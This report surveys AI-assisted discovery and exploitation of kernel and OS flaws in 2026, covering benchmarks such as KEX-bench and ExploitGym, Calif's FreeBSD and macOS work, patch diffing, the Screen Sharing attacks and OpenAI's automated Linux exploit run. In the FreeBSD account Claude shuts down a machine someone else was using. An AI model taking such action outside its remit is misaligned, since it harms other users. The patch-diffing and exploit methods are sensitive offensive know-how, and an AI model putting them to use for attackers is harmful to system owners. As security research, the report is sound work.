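| Copy Fail | 29 April | Taeyang Lee and the tool Xint Code | A human had the idea, and an AI tool searched the code |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May | Hyunwoo Kim | No sign of any |
| Fragnesia | 13 May | William Bowling | Found with the help of an AI auditing tool |

The security firm Theori found Copy Fail, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). On the flaw's website, also called Copy Fail, Theori says that the tool Xint Code found it in about an hour, and advertises audits that need only "one operator prompt". The site's question-and-answer page describes the discovery more modestly, as AI-assisted. Lee first suspected that the kernel's encryption code might mishandle in-memory copies of files, and that few people had looked for this type of flaw. Xint Code then checked all of the kernel's encryption code, and Copy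 Fail was the most serious flaw it found. The one-hour figure therefore excludes the time Lee needed to come up with the idea.

Copy Fail is a logic error that can be exploited with a 732-byte script. Theori ran the script unchanged on four major Linux distributions and got root access on each. It didn't need lucky timing or knowledge of memory addresses, so mitigations against memory corruption didn't stop it. In this case the difficult part was finding the flaw, and AI helped with that.

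Kim's *Dirty Frag* presents the exploit as a chain of two flaws and doesn't mention AI. The Chinese security company Antiy also treats it as a human discovery, arguing in *Thinking of “Attack Primitive” Based on Dirty Frag Vulnerability Discovery Process* that recognising two imperfect flaws as complementary took human judgement. This is Antiy's inference, and Kim may have used AI without mentioning it. AI had at least an indirect part, however. It had helped to discover Copy Fail, and a forum comment by john_strinlai quotes Kim's write-up as saying that Copy Fail motivated the research.

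Bowling found the Linux kernel vulnerability Fragnesia with an auditing tool made by the security firm Zellic, according to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), instead credits Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak, probably by mistake.

It is also unclear how old Fragnesia is. Kim wrote that the fix for one of the two Dirty Frag flaws accidentally introduced it on 5 May. But according to the page where the exploit was published, every kernel version affected by Dirty Frag was vulnerable, which would make Fragnesia much older. Schaumann (2026), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, pointed out the contradiction and asked which account was right. If Kim was right, Bowling and the tool found the flaw within about a week of the faulty fix, and people who repair kernels in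 a hurry would have to expect someone to check their work with AI almost immediately.

### From a crash to control

A crash shows that a program accessed memory it shouldn't have. To exploit most memory flaws, an attacker must also reliably control what the program reads or writes there, an ability exploit builders call a primitive. With a buffer overflow, for example, the attacker has to get something useful placed next to the overflowing block. This is much of the work, and it is hard in a kernel because every running program is using the kernel's memory at the same time.

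Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, measured this step on its own. Their benchmark, KEX-bench, published in September 2026, has 45 tasks based on 40 known vulnerabilities, half of them in Linux and half in Windows. Each task asks for one primitive:

- revealing a secret kernel address
- making the kernel jump to a chosen place in its code
- reading a protected piece of memory
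- overwriting a protected piece of memory
- writing a chosen value to a chosen address (the only type used for Windows)

The agent gets a description of the vulnerability and the fix. An automatic checker sets a new target value or address for each run, so the agent can't pass by repeating an old answer. Causing a crash is not enough to pass.

| Model | Linux: crash | Linux: primitive | Windows: crash | Windows: primitive |
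|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

On Linux, the two OpenAI models in the table each caused a confirmed kernel fault in 17 tasks but reached the primitive in only 5 and 3. On Windows, the agents rarely caused a crash. This doesn't prove that Windows is safer, because the Windows tasks also involved a different primitive and different tools, and the agents had no source code.

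When Jang and colleagues also gave the agents a working demonstration of each vulnerability, Opus 4.6 solved 31 of the 45 tasks instead of 15. A demonstration shows how to reach the flaw and often how to arrange memory around it. Real attackers can often get this help too, because researchers often publish demonstrations once a fix is out. Even with the demonstrations, Opus 4.6 failed on 12 of the 20 Windows tasks.

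The Arizona group ran into the same obstacle with a Linux flaw that four years of fuzzing and code review had missed. The flaw was a race condition, which causes a fault only when two operations overlap with particular timing. The agent directed a fuzzer to the right functions, worked out the cause of the resulting crash within several hours and wrote a program that reproduced it. It then tried for two days to build an exploit but failed, because one of the kernel's safety checks stopped the program too early.

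A human expert solved this by using an unrelated part of the kernel to delay the critical moment. The expert also steered the agent away from techniques that newer kernels block, which it could otherwise have ruled out only by trying them. With that help, the agent finished the exploit, which won $10,000 from kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for Linux kernel exploits. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that exploiting difficult flaws in a well-protected Linux kernel still requires human expertise at critical points. This seems right for Opus 4.6, the model they used. Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview, which chained Linux flaws without such help, suggest that the need for human expertise was already shrinking.

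### Testing and repairing an exploit for FreeBSD

An exploit seldom works the first time, and agents are good at running it, reading the error and trying again. The best-documented example is Calif's work on the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, which was in code that handles logins for NFS, a service for sharing files over a network. FreeBSD published an advisory about the flaw on 26 March 2026. Three days later, at 9:45 a.m., Calif asked Claude to turn the advisory into an exploit, and by 5 p.m. it had one that gave root access over the network. Calif's *MAD Bugs* puts the total at about eight hours, of which Claude worked for about four.

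Claude first set up a vulnerable FreeBSD machine to practise on, with remote debugging to read the records of each crash. It initially miscalculated memory locations and used the crash records to correct them. Later, the program meant to give the attacker control kept crashing. Claude traced this to settings left over from the debugger and cleared them. It ended up with two exploits that worked in different ways.

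Calif published all 44 of the human's messages. Many are complaints or questions, such as why Claude had shut down a machine that someone else was using. In a few, the human helped by telling Claude that FreeBSD doesn't randomise its kernel's addresses, pointing it to an earlier exploit with a technique it could copy, and rejecting ideas that required access an outside attacker wouldn't have. So the human had to understand the goal and recognise a false success, but Claude did nearly all of the technical work.

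Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited the same flaw with no human involvement after the initial request. It took several hours and scanned hundreds of files. They add that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance when an independent company, presumably Calif, used it to build an exploit.

FreeBSD was an unusually easy target, though. Its kernel sits at predictable addresses, and the vulnerable code lacked the guard value that usually detects this sort of overflow. Bajaj and colleagues point out that exploiting it took little more than a usable memory flaw, and a reader commenting on Calif's post compared the result to the exploits of the 1990s. This is a fair objection to treating FreeBSD as a stand-in for Linux or macOS, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who runs the affected service, because attackers look for places where defences are missing and an agent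 can try thousands of them.

The case also shows how hard it is to judge whether a flaw is exploitable by reading the code. Carlini and colleagues write that they might at first have dismissed this one as unexploitable because they would have expected the guard value to be there. They learned it was missing when the model's exploit worked.

### Full exploits and the effect of mitigations

Jang and colleagues stopped at the primitive, but ExploitGym, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, requires a complete exploit. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a website's code) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours and one attempt. The attempt succeeds only if the agent breaks in through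 the assigned flaw. A second AI model checks this by reading the agent's work.

With standard defences off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or about 17%. GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54, and none of the other four models solved more than 15. Ordinary programs accounted for 107 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes, so the leading totals are a limited measure of how well models can attack operating systems. GPT-5.5 solved 22 Linux kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, while no other model solved more than one.

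Wang and colleagues then turned on standard defences and reran the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Other four models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

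The defences stopped most of the exploits, and a larger share of those from weaker models. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 about 18% and GPT-5.4 under 6%. This suggests that defences become less effective as models improve, although the kernel numbers are small and each model had only one attempt. The defences in the kernel tests were randomised addresses and limits on what an ordinary program can request from the kernel. None was as strong as Apple's MIE.

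Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack impossible without an extra flaw or secret from defences that only make it tedious. They expect the second group to lose much of its value because a model doesn't get tired. They put address randomisation in the first group, and the Linux chains fit this description, since Mythos Preview needed an additional flaw to learn the addresses. But in ExploitGym, some agents got past randomisation by trying many possibilities or by picking up indirect clues to the addresses, so its strength depends on the target.

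### Why the results differ so much

In 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a small set of known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, solved 17% of ExploitGym, so GPT-4's tasks must have been much easier. Such percentages mean little unless the reader knows what the agent had to do and what help it got.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's own test on Linux. Its researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, tried to write a root exploit for each and succeeded more than half the time, or on at least 21 of the original 100. The same model succeeded on 12 of 193 kernel tasks in ExploitGym, about 6%, so other differences must explain the gap.

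One difference is which flaws the model could use. Anthropic let it skip 60 of the 100 flaws and use additional ones if one wasn't enough. In ExploitGym, it had to use the flaw it was given, even if that flaw was impossible to exploit, and Wang and colleagues don't know how many were. An attacker wouldn't be bound by this rule, and the ExploitGym results roughly show how much it matters. Mythos Preview broke in on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it used a flaw other than the assigned one. For GPT-5.5, the numbers were 210 and 90. In most of these cases, the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying.

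More time also helps some models find more exploits. ExploitGym allows two hours per task, whereas Anthropic says only that one of its Linux exploits took less than a day. When Wang and colleagues extended ExploitGym's limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well past two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

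A larger budget also allows more attempts. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on their Linux tasks, with demonstrations provided. It solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 tasks in each run, and 21 at least once across the five runs. Someone who can pay for repeated attempts and needs only one to succeed would get much more out of the model than its single-run score suggests.

The software around the model can matter almost as much as the model itself. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same tasks and tools, one agent program solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks and another solved 10. On Windows, the two programs hardly differed.

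Scores also depend on what a benchmark counts as success. Opus 4.6 reached the primitive in 14 of 25 Linux tasks in KEX-bench, but built a full exploit in only one of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks. The model also received the fix for each flaw in KEX-bench, but not in ExploitGym. Both scores are consistent with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero at building exploits unaided.

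When a model exploits a known vulnerability, it may have seen the solution during training. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions for exploiting older Linux flaws. They don't think this explains their results, because the model also wrote exploits of similar difficulty for new flaws, but most of those exploits were still secret when they wrote this.

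Differences in model, time, budget and choice of flaw also affect comparisons between these benchmarks and OpenAI's later bulk run on Linux. ExploitGym's strict rule is right for a vendor deciding whether one particular flaw is dangerous. But an attacker who wants root access on a Linux server can use any flaw that works, so tests that let the agent choose are closer to the real threat.

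## Turning a security update into an exploit

Attackers don't have to find a new flaw if a known one works. Vendors publish fixes every month, and each fix points to a flaw that remains on every machine without the update. Owners used to have some time to install updates, because few people could work backwards from a fix to an exploit, and the work was slow. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack on Windows machines in 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. Of 25 vulnerabilities that Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

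### How a fix gives its bug away

A security update contains the corrected program, and anyone who kept the old version can compare the two, a technique called patch diffing. If the vendor publishes its source code, the comparison shows the changed lines directly. Otherwise, the researcher compares the compiled programs function by function, usually with a decompiler. For example, the new version of the photo viewer that trusted the picture size given in a file contains one extra check on that size. Anyone who sees the check can guess what kind of file would cause trouble in the old version.

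The release notes narrow the search further. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2* (2026) lists a kernel flaw that an app might use to write kernel memory, and describes the fix as improved input checking. Owners need some of this information to decide how urgently to update, but an attacker can also use it to choose which part of the system to compare between versions.

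This work suits AI agents because it avoids much of the difficulty of finding new flaws. In Heelan's experiment, o3 did much better when it had less code to read, and comparing the two versions may leave very little. The agent can also use the two versions to check a suspected flaw. If an input crashes the old version but not the new one, the agent has almost certainly hit the flaw that the vendor fixed.

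### What Claude could rebuild from a fix

*An Apple Kernel Bug, Brought to You by Microsoft* (Maine and Dang, 2026), which Calif published on 22 April, describes a trial of this kind. Calif gave Claude a link to the security notes for macOS 26.4, a Mac running that version and a virtual machine running the older 26.3.2. Claude listed the flaws in the notes, ranked them and reproduced two. Only one reproduction worked reliably. Calif believes that flaw is CVE-2026-28825, but Apple's entries are too similar to be sure.

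Claude began by comparing the messages stored in the old and new versions of the Mac's file-sharing software. The new version had an additional error message about a length that was too large. This led Claude to a function that Apple had enlarged by 60 bytes to add a missing size check. Within a few hours of receiving the notes, Claude had, without help, produced a program that crashed the kernel of the older system.

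The program only crashed the Mac, however, and Claude underestimated the flaw, concluding that only Macs with an unusual setting were vulnerable. Maine and Dang removed the setting and the machine still crashed every time, so any unpatched Mac that connected to a malicious file server was at risk. A mistake like this probably harms a defender more than an attacker. The attacker can try the program on an ordinary Mac, while a defender who trusted Claude's report might have put off the update.

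Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic then tested whether models could turn a fix into a complete exploit. They took 18 fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code, and gave each model the changed source code along with the old and new versions. Claude Mythos Preview produced a working crash for 14 of the flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It turned eight into exploits that could run an attacker's code, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two such exploits.

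Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in its source code before it releases the version that contains them. For these 18 flaws, the median gap was 19 days. An attacker who had an exploit on the first day could have used it for more than two weeks before any user could install the fix. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

The researchers also tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which the models had no source code. They gave the models the old and new programs, a decompiled version, a list of the functions that differed, and Microsoft's advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the machine using 18 of the flaws and went from an ordinary account to SYSTEM, the Windows counterpart of root, using eight. Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes but never reached SYSTEM.

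The preparation seems to have mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused crashes with 13 of these 21 flaws, but with only 1 of the 20 Windows flaws in KEX-bench. Xiao and colleagues gave it three attempts at each flaw and a test machine that crashed at the first memory error, which makes a flaw much easier to notice. The two sets of flaws also differed, so it is hard to say how much each of these helped.

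Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no specialised expertise can now turn a month of fixes into working exploits in an afternoon. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Experts had built the test machines and scripts, and Mythos Preview failed to produce a full exploit for more than half of the flaws. The Firefox test covered only the engine that runs website code, so an attack on a real user would also have to get past the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits all required an account on the machine. Still, an attacker needs only one working route to SYSTEM, not exploits for all 21 flaws.

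The results also cast some doubt on the ratings that owners use to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of them. Many crashes can't be turned into working exploits, so this alone doesn't refute the ratings, but the model did gain SYSTEM privileges through one flaw in the "unlikely" group.

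### The Screen Sharing bugs

Calif built its two remote exploits this way in four hours in August 2026, and attacks on real Macs followed within days. They involved Screen Sharing, a macOS feature that lets someone at another computer see and control a Mac. It is off by default, but companies often turn it on for Macs that nobody sits at. The program that answers these connections runs as root.

Several Screen Sharing bugs became public within two weeks, and news reports often confused them. *Inside the screensharingd bugs* (Fitzl, 2026) distinguishes them. The security firm Bynario reported CVE-2026-43760, which an attacker can exploit only with a Screen Sharing password. Pedro Vilaça, a researcher known online as osxreverser, had separately found a much worse bug that requires no login, and had not told Apple about it. Apple's July update fixed Vilaça's bug anyway, perhaps by accident while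 fixing something nearby. The update did not fix CVE-2026-65400, another login bypass in the same part of the program.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Apple releases macOS 26.6, which closes Bynario's and Vilaça's bugs |
| 29 July | Bynario describes its bug, and Vilaça releases a disguised program that demonstrates the worse one |
| 1–2 August | A researcher called bl4sty works out how Vilaça's program works and publishes an explanation and a more powerful version |
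| 6 August | Apple releases macOS 26.6.1, an emergency update that fixes CVE-2026-65400 |
| 8 August | Calif starts comparing versions and has exploits for Vilaça's bug and CVE-2026-65400 about four hours later |
| 12 August | The Dutch cyber security centre reports attacks |

Apple's July notes had three entries for the Screen Sharing server, but Apple didn't mention in any of them that someone could get in without a password. A Mac owner who read them couldn't tell how urgent the update was. Vilaça knew because his own exploit had stopped working, and anyone who closely compared the software before and after the update could have found out too.

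The emergency update first interested Calif because, as the company explains in *Password Fiction* (Esser, 2026), Apple releases such updates only for critical problems. This one contained a single fix, and its notes named Screen Sharing, so there was little to compare. Calif then made the same comparison for Vilaça's bug, using the July update.

Both bugs were logic errors. In Vilaça's bug, the login code treated a failed check as a successful one. In CVE-2026-65400, it did not correctly track how far the login had progressed, and the attacker needed only the name of an account. Neither bug involved corrupted memory, so MIE and randomised addresses offered no protection. Calif also avoided most of the work that had made its May exploit difficult, since there was no memory to arrange and no tag to bypass. Esser reports that the exploits work every time on any unpatched Mac with Screen Sharing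 turned on.

AI's contribution is less clear. The Next Web's *An AI agent built a working exploit for this macOS flaw* reports that an agent produced both exploits. Esser writes only that everyone in the story except Vilaça was "running a model", and doesn't describe what Calif's model did. Bynario had found its bug with GPT-5.5, and bl4sty used AI for the explanation of Vilaça's bug. That explanation was public before Calif started, so the exploit for CVE-2026-65400 is the better measure of what a team can do from an update alone. Even that exploit may not have needed AI. Esser thinks anybody could probably rebuild the bug from the update, and an experienced researcher working by hand might have needed a day or two.

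### The attacks that followed

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL) published the first official report of attacks on 12 August in its advisory *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in macOS Screen Sharing door Apple* (2026). The centre had learned of break-ins on several systems whose Screen Sharing port was open to the internet. In every case, the attackers had gained root access and installed software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero.

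Microsoft said on 18 August that it had seen attacks on a "limited number of macOS devices", according to The Hacker News (2026). After getting in, the attackers set up a separate way to return and deleted logs before starting the miner, so installing Apple's update afterwards would not have removed them. Tanium's *Critical macOS Screen Sharing Authentication Bypass* (2026) reports that on the same day, the US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. CISA had first scored the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and did not raise the score to 9.8 until 14 August. An organisation that orders its updates by score could have delayed this one for the whole first week.

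Vilaça had earlier scanned the internet and found about 40,000 Macs with Screen Sharing reachable, almost half of them in the United States. Most were on home connections, but some belonged to universities and companies. Some of those Macs will have installed the updates in time, but Huntress' *Latest macOS Update Patches Pre-Auth Remote Code Execution Screen Sharing Vulnerability* (2026) found that some Mac rental companies were still supplying new machines with a vulnerable version of macOS and Screen Sharing turned on.

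Nobody has published how many Macs the attackers broke into or when they started. They may have been exploiting CVE-2026-65400 before Apple fixed it, in which case they didn't need the emergency update to develop their exploit. No public evidence shows that they used AI. They may not have needed it, because a public demonstration existed from the beginning of August, and the Dutch centre mentioned one in the same revision that reported the attacks.

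It isn't certain which bug the attackers used. The Dutch centre and Microsoft both name CVE-2026-65400, but the public demonstration probably used Vilaça's bug. Although Huntress files the demonstration under CVE-2026-65400, it describes the error that Esser and Fitzl attribute to Vilaça's bug, and it notes that the public demonstrations affect only versions before the July update. If the attackers copied the demonstration, their victims had missed an update that was 16 days old when the Dutch centre reported the attacks. If they used CVE-2026-65400, the fix was only six days old at that point, and someone had built an exploit without published instructions.

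The case is therefore good evidence that attacks can follow very closely on a fix and that a capable team can reconstruct a simple bug in hours, but it is poor evidence that AI caused the attacks. AI may have contributed indirectly through bl4sty's work. Starting from a disguised program that could only read files, bl4sty published an explanation and a tool that could also write them.

### How long attackers take after a fix

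It is hard to tell whether the Screen Sharing attacks were unusually fast, because the available statistics measure different things. The most alarming figure comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning seven days before the fix. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024.

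The mean time from fix to exploitation can be negative even when most attacks come after the fix. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its fix and three others 10 days after theirs. The mean is minus 7.5 days, although updating within a week would have prevented three of the four attacks. Mandiant's figure includes both zero-days and N-day exploits, and faster patch diffing affects only the N-day exploits.

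The security company VulnCheck measures the time from the publication of a flaw's CVE number to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* instead measures from public disclosure to observed exploitation, and reports an average of 44 days for 2025, down from 745 in 2020.

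| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Release of the fix | First exploitation, even if it came earlier | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Garrity | Publication of the CVE number | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 in early 2026 |
| TechRadar | Public disclosure | Observed exploitation | Average of 44 days in 2025 |

Even for a single flaw, the measured time to exploitation depends on which dates are used. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, measures up to the date CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, which gives 12 days for CVE-2026-65400. VulnCheck's method would give six days or fewer, since the Dutch report came six days after publication. Mandiant's method would require the date of the first attack, which nobody has published.

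Garrity's most useful figure for judging whether AI has made N-day attacks faster is the number of vulnerabilities attacked within 31 days of publication. It was about 200 for vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026, against comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. This number should have risen if many criminals were already using AI to turn new fixes into exploits. The falling median is weaker evidence because it covers flaws of all ages that attackers were first seen exploiting in the period, so it can drop when attackers switch to newer flaws, even if they work no faster.

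However, the count ends in June, before the Screen Sharing attacks, and attacks often come to light long after they happen. It also provides little evidence about operating systems. A third of the flaws in Garrity's data were in software for managing websites, and the three that Mandiant most often saw attackers use to break in were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, according to SecurityWeek. Most of the long decline in Mandiant's figure came before AI models could build exploits like those in Anthropic's tests, and Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

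### Apple's earlier updates

On 29 June 2026, Apple released 26.5.2 for iPhones, iPads and Macs, with security fixes that had already appeared in the 26.6 betas. Apple normally holds most security fixes for the next regular version, which developers and volunteers first test as a beta. Anyone can compare the beta with the current version to look for the flaws it fixes, while most users have to wait for the finished release. Apple said that AI speeds up the development of hacking tools, so it had to shorten the time between a fix first becoming public and reaching customers, Satter of Reuters reported.

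The beta period has become a problem because attackers can study a fix before the finished version is released. If a fix appears in a beta on day 0 and in the finished version on day 28, a user who installs the finished version five days later gives attackers 33 days to develop and use an exploit.

| Time to build an exploit from the fix | Exposure if users wait for the finished version | Exposure if everyone gets the fix on day 0 |
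|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 days | None |
| 2 days | 31 days | 3 days |

When attackers needed a month, the beta period added almost nothing to this user's exposure. If they need two days, it accounts for 28 of the 31 days. Apple's change makes sense even if only a few attackers work that fast.

The change is limited so far. The Next Web's *Apple says it is shipping security updates early* (2026) notes that Apple didn't specify how much earlier fixes would arrive or which ones it would move forward. Most fixes in the June update concerned web content, and the two bugs behind Calif's MIE exploit weren't fixed until 26.6. SANS Internet Storm Center's *June 2026 Apple Updates* (2026) adds that Apple left out its watches, televisions and headsets, which it usually updates at the same time. Apple's systems share a lot of code, so a fix for the iPhone may reveal a flaw that is still unpatched on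 another device.

Releasing a fix sooner also gives attackers an earlier hint about the vulnerability, and releasing it separately makes the hint clearer and attracts more attention. SANS counted 187 vulnerabilities in Apple's July release, and an attacker would have had to work out which were worth the effort. The emergency update in August fixed only one. Calif looked at that update because of its unusual timing, and its small size helped.

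Hiding a fix among many others protects users less than it used to, though. Claude went through the several dozen entries for macOS 26.4 without anyone telling it which to choose, and a longer list would mainly make the run take longer. Holding back a fix also leaves users exposed to anyone who already knows about the bug, as Vilaça did. For people whose machines update automatically, releasing the fix earlier is almost certainly better.

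The hint that a fix gives attackers does more harm to owners who can't install the fix quickly. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems and medical devices that can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods. If a hospital updates its machines on the first Sunday of each month, a fix released the day before leaves attackers one day to use it, but an emergency fix released the day after leaves them about four weeks. Microsoft's fixed monthly date lets such owners plan around the release. They can't plan around emergency updates, and this does them more harm the faster attackers can work from a fix.

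## What an exploit costs with AI

Building an exploit faster with AI doesn't necessarily make it cheaper, because hours of model use also cost money. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had built 948 root exploits for Linux in one run, at $1,279 each in model use. An attacker's savings at that rate would depend on what such exploits cost before AI and how often the attacker needs a new one.

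### Before AI

Professional exploit developers rarely show outsiders their records, but one group did so for RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Timothy Bogart. RAND called the group BUSBY to protect its anonymity, and some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The records ran from 2002 to 2016 and covered dozens of exploits for Microsoft and Linux systems, as well as attacks on products from Mozilla, Google and Adobe.

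Once the group had found an exploitable vulnerability, it needed a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit, according to the study's key findings as reproduced in Infowarrior's mailing-list post *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*. This figure excludes the search for the vulnerability, which could take much longer. At an illustrative rate of $1,000 a day for an expert, building the exploit alone would cost $22,000.

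That effort was worthwhile because an exploit and its vulnerability survived for 6.9 years on average. A quarter were gone after about a year and a half, but another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Over the average lifetime, 22 days of development works out to about three days per year of use.

Outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of any given stock of zero-days in a year. At that rate, fewer than 10% would be gone after a year and a half, but the lifetime figures show a quarter of exploits gone by then. Perhaps many exploits stopped working for other reasons, such as a vendor happening to rewrite the code, or RAND may have calculated the two figures from different sets of exploits.

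Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may be unusual. It also notes that RAND measured how often flaws became public, not how often rivals found them and kept them secret. If two spy agencies held the same Windows exploit for five years without disclosing it, the 5.7% would not include that overlap. This problem affects the 22-day figure less, since BUSBY could see how long its own work took, but the figure still describes one skilled group.

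### Why the price of an exploit isn't its cost

Market prices are another possible guide to what exploits cost. Researchers can sell to two kinds of buyer. Vendors and other organisations pay rewards, called bounties, for reports of flaws so that the flaws can be fixed. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mainly to governments that want to use them.

Google awarded a $10,000 bounty for the Linux kernel exploit that the Arizona State University group built with Claude Opus 4.6 and a human expert. Broker prices are less certain. One research firm told RAND that it charged three to five times the prices on the 2016 list of Zerodium, a broker that published what it paid for exploits, according to the extracts in blkstone's *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017). Part of that gap may be a dealer's usual markup.

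Neither kind of price measures how much work went into the exploit. In the same extracts, RAND writes that the buyer often decides what to buy and for how much, regardless of how long the exploit took to find or build. Suppose two Linux exploits each took 22 days. One works every time, and nobody else has it. The other crashes the machine on every second attempt, and three other customers already have it. An intelligence agency might pay ten times as much for the first, because a crash could expose the operation and each additional owner makes it more likely that someone will discover the flaw.

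A broker may pay more than a vendor because the flaw stays secret. A vendor that pays a bounty then fixes the flaw, and the exploit works only on machines without the update. A broker's customer pays for the exploit to keep working, and the seller may have to give up public credit and the chance to report the flaw. The price also has to cover failures, so a researcher who finishes only one project in three must earn enough from it to pay for all three.

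If AI lowers the cost of building exploits, their prices won't necessarily fall in proportion. Prices should fall where many sellers can now offer the same exploit. A buyer who wants an exclusive and reliable way into a well-protected system may still pay a great deal, even if the seller spent only a few thousand dollars on a model.

### OpenAI's Linux run

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, offers a direct measure of cost. The company had built an automated pipeline, a series of steps in which agents pass their results on to other agents, and used it on the Linux kernel in mid-October. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes five stages:

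1. Agents choose security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, and look there for possible flaws.
2. Agents try to reproduce each flaw on a running system in a closed test environment, and keep the evidence.
3. Agents test whether the flaw could leak information or give root access, and write an exploit to demonstrate it.
4. Agents write a fix.
5. Human security researchers check the exploit, the fix and the proposed severity before OpenAI reports the flaw to the kernel's maintainers.

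The run produced 2,308 candidate flaws and cost $1,213,430 in API credits, which customers buy to use OpenAI's models. Each figure below is the whole bill divided by the number of flaws that got through that stage.

| Result | Number | Share of candidates | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | 100% | $526 |
| Flaws reproduced on a running system | 1,724 | 75% | $704 |
| Working root exploits | 948 | 41% | $1,280 |

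The last figure is $1,279.99 before rounding. OpenAI gives it as $1,279, and Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives it as roughly $1,280. Each exploit uses a different flaw.

Three quarters of the candidates were real, a large improvement on Heelan's 2025 experiment with o3, in which about one in fifty of the model's reports was useful. However, o3 could not test its findings. OpenAI's agents turned 55% of the reproduced flaws into root exploits and another 291 into demonstrations that leak information from the kernel. If no flaw is counted twice, the agents got neither root access nor a leak from the remaining 485.

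Mythos Preview also exploited more than half of the flaws it attempted in Anthropic's Linux test that spring, but only after setting aside 60 of 100 as unpromising. OpenAI's agents examined only code that an ordinary user can reach, which probably excluded many unexploitable flaws early. They still attempted far more flaws than Mythos Preview and succeeded about as often.

The pipeline reproduced the 1,724 flaws within 30 hours. The exploits may have taken longer, because The Hacker News' headline gives 30 hours for the whole run, but the OpenAI passage quoted in the article gives that figure only for the reproductions. Either way, the pipeline was far faster than a human expert, who would need 57 years to build 948 exploits at 22 days each, working every day.

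According to OpenAI, the agents also discovered at least ten exploitation techniques that were new to its researchers. Four involve the arrangement of kernel memory, one involves a general form of type confusion, and five are data-only techniques, like Calif's Mac exploit. In May, Calif thought that models could have trouble with unfamiliar defences. The Linux run shows that agents can do more than repeat known methods, but it doesn't settle whether they would have trouble with Apple's MIE.

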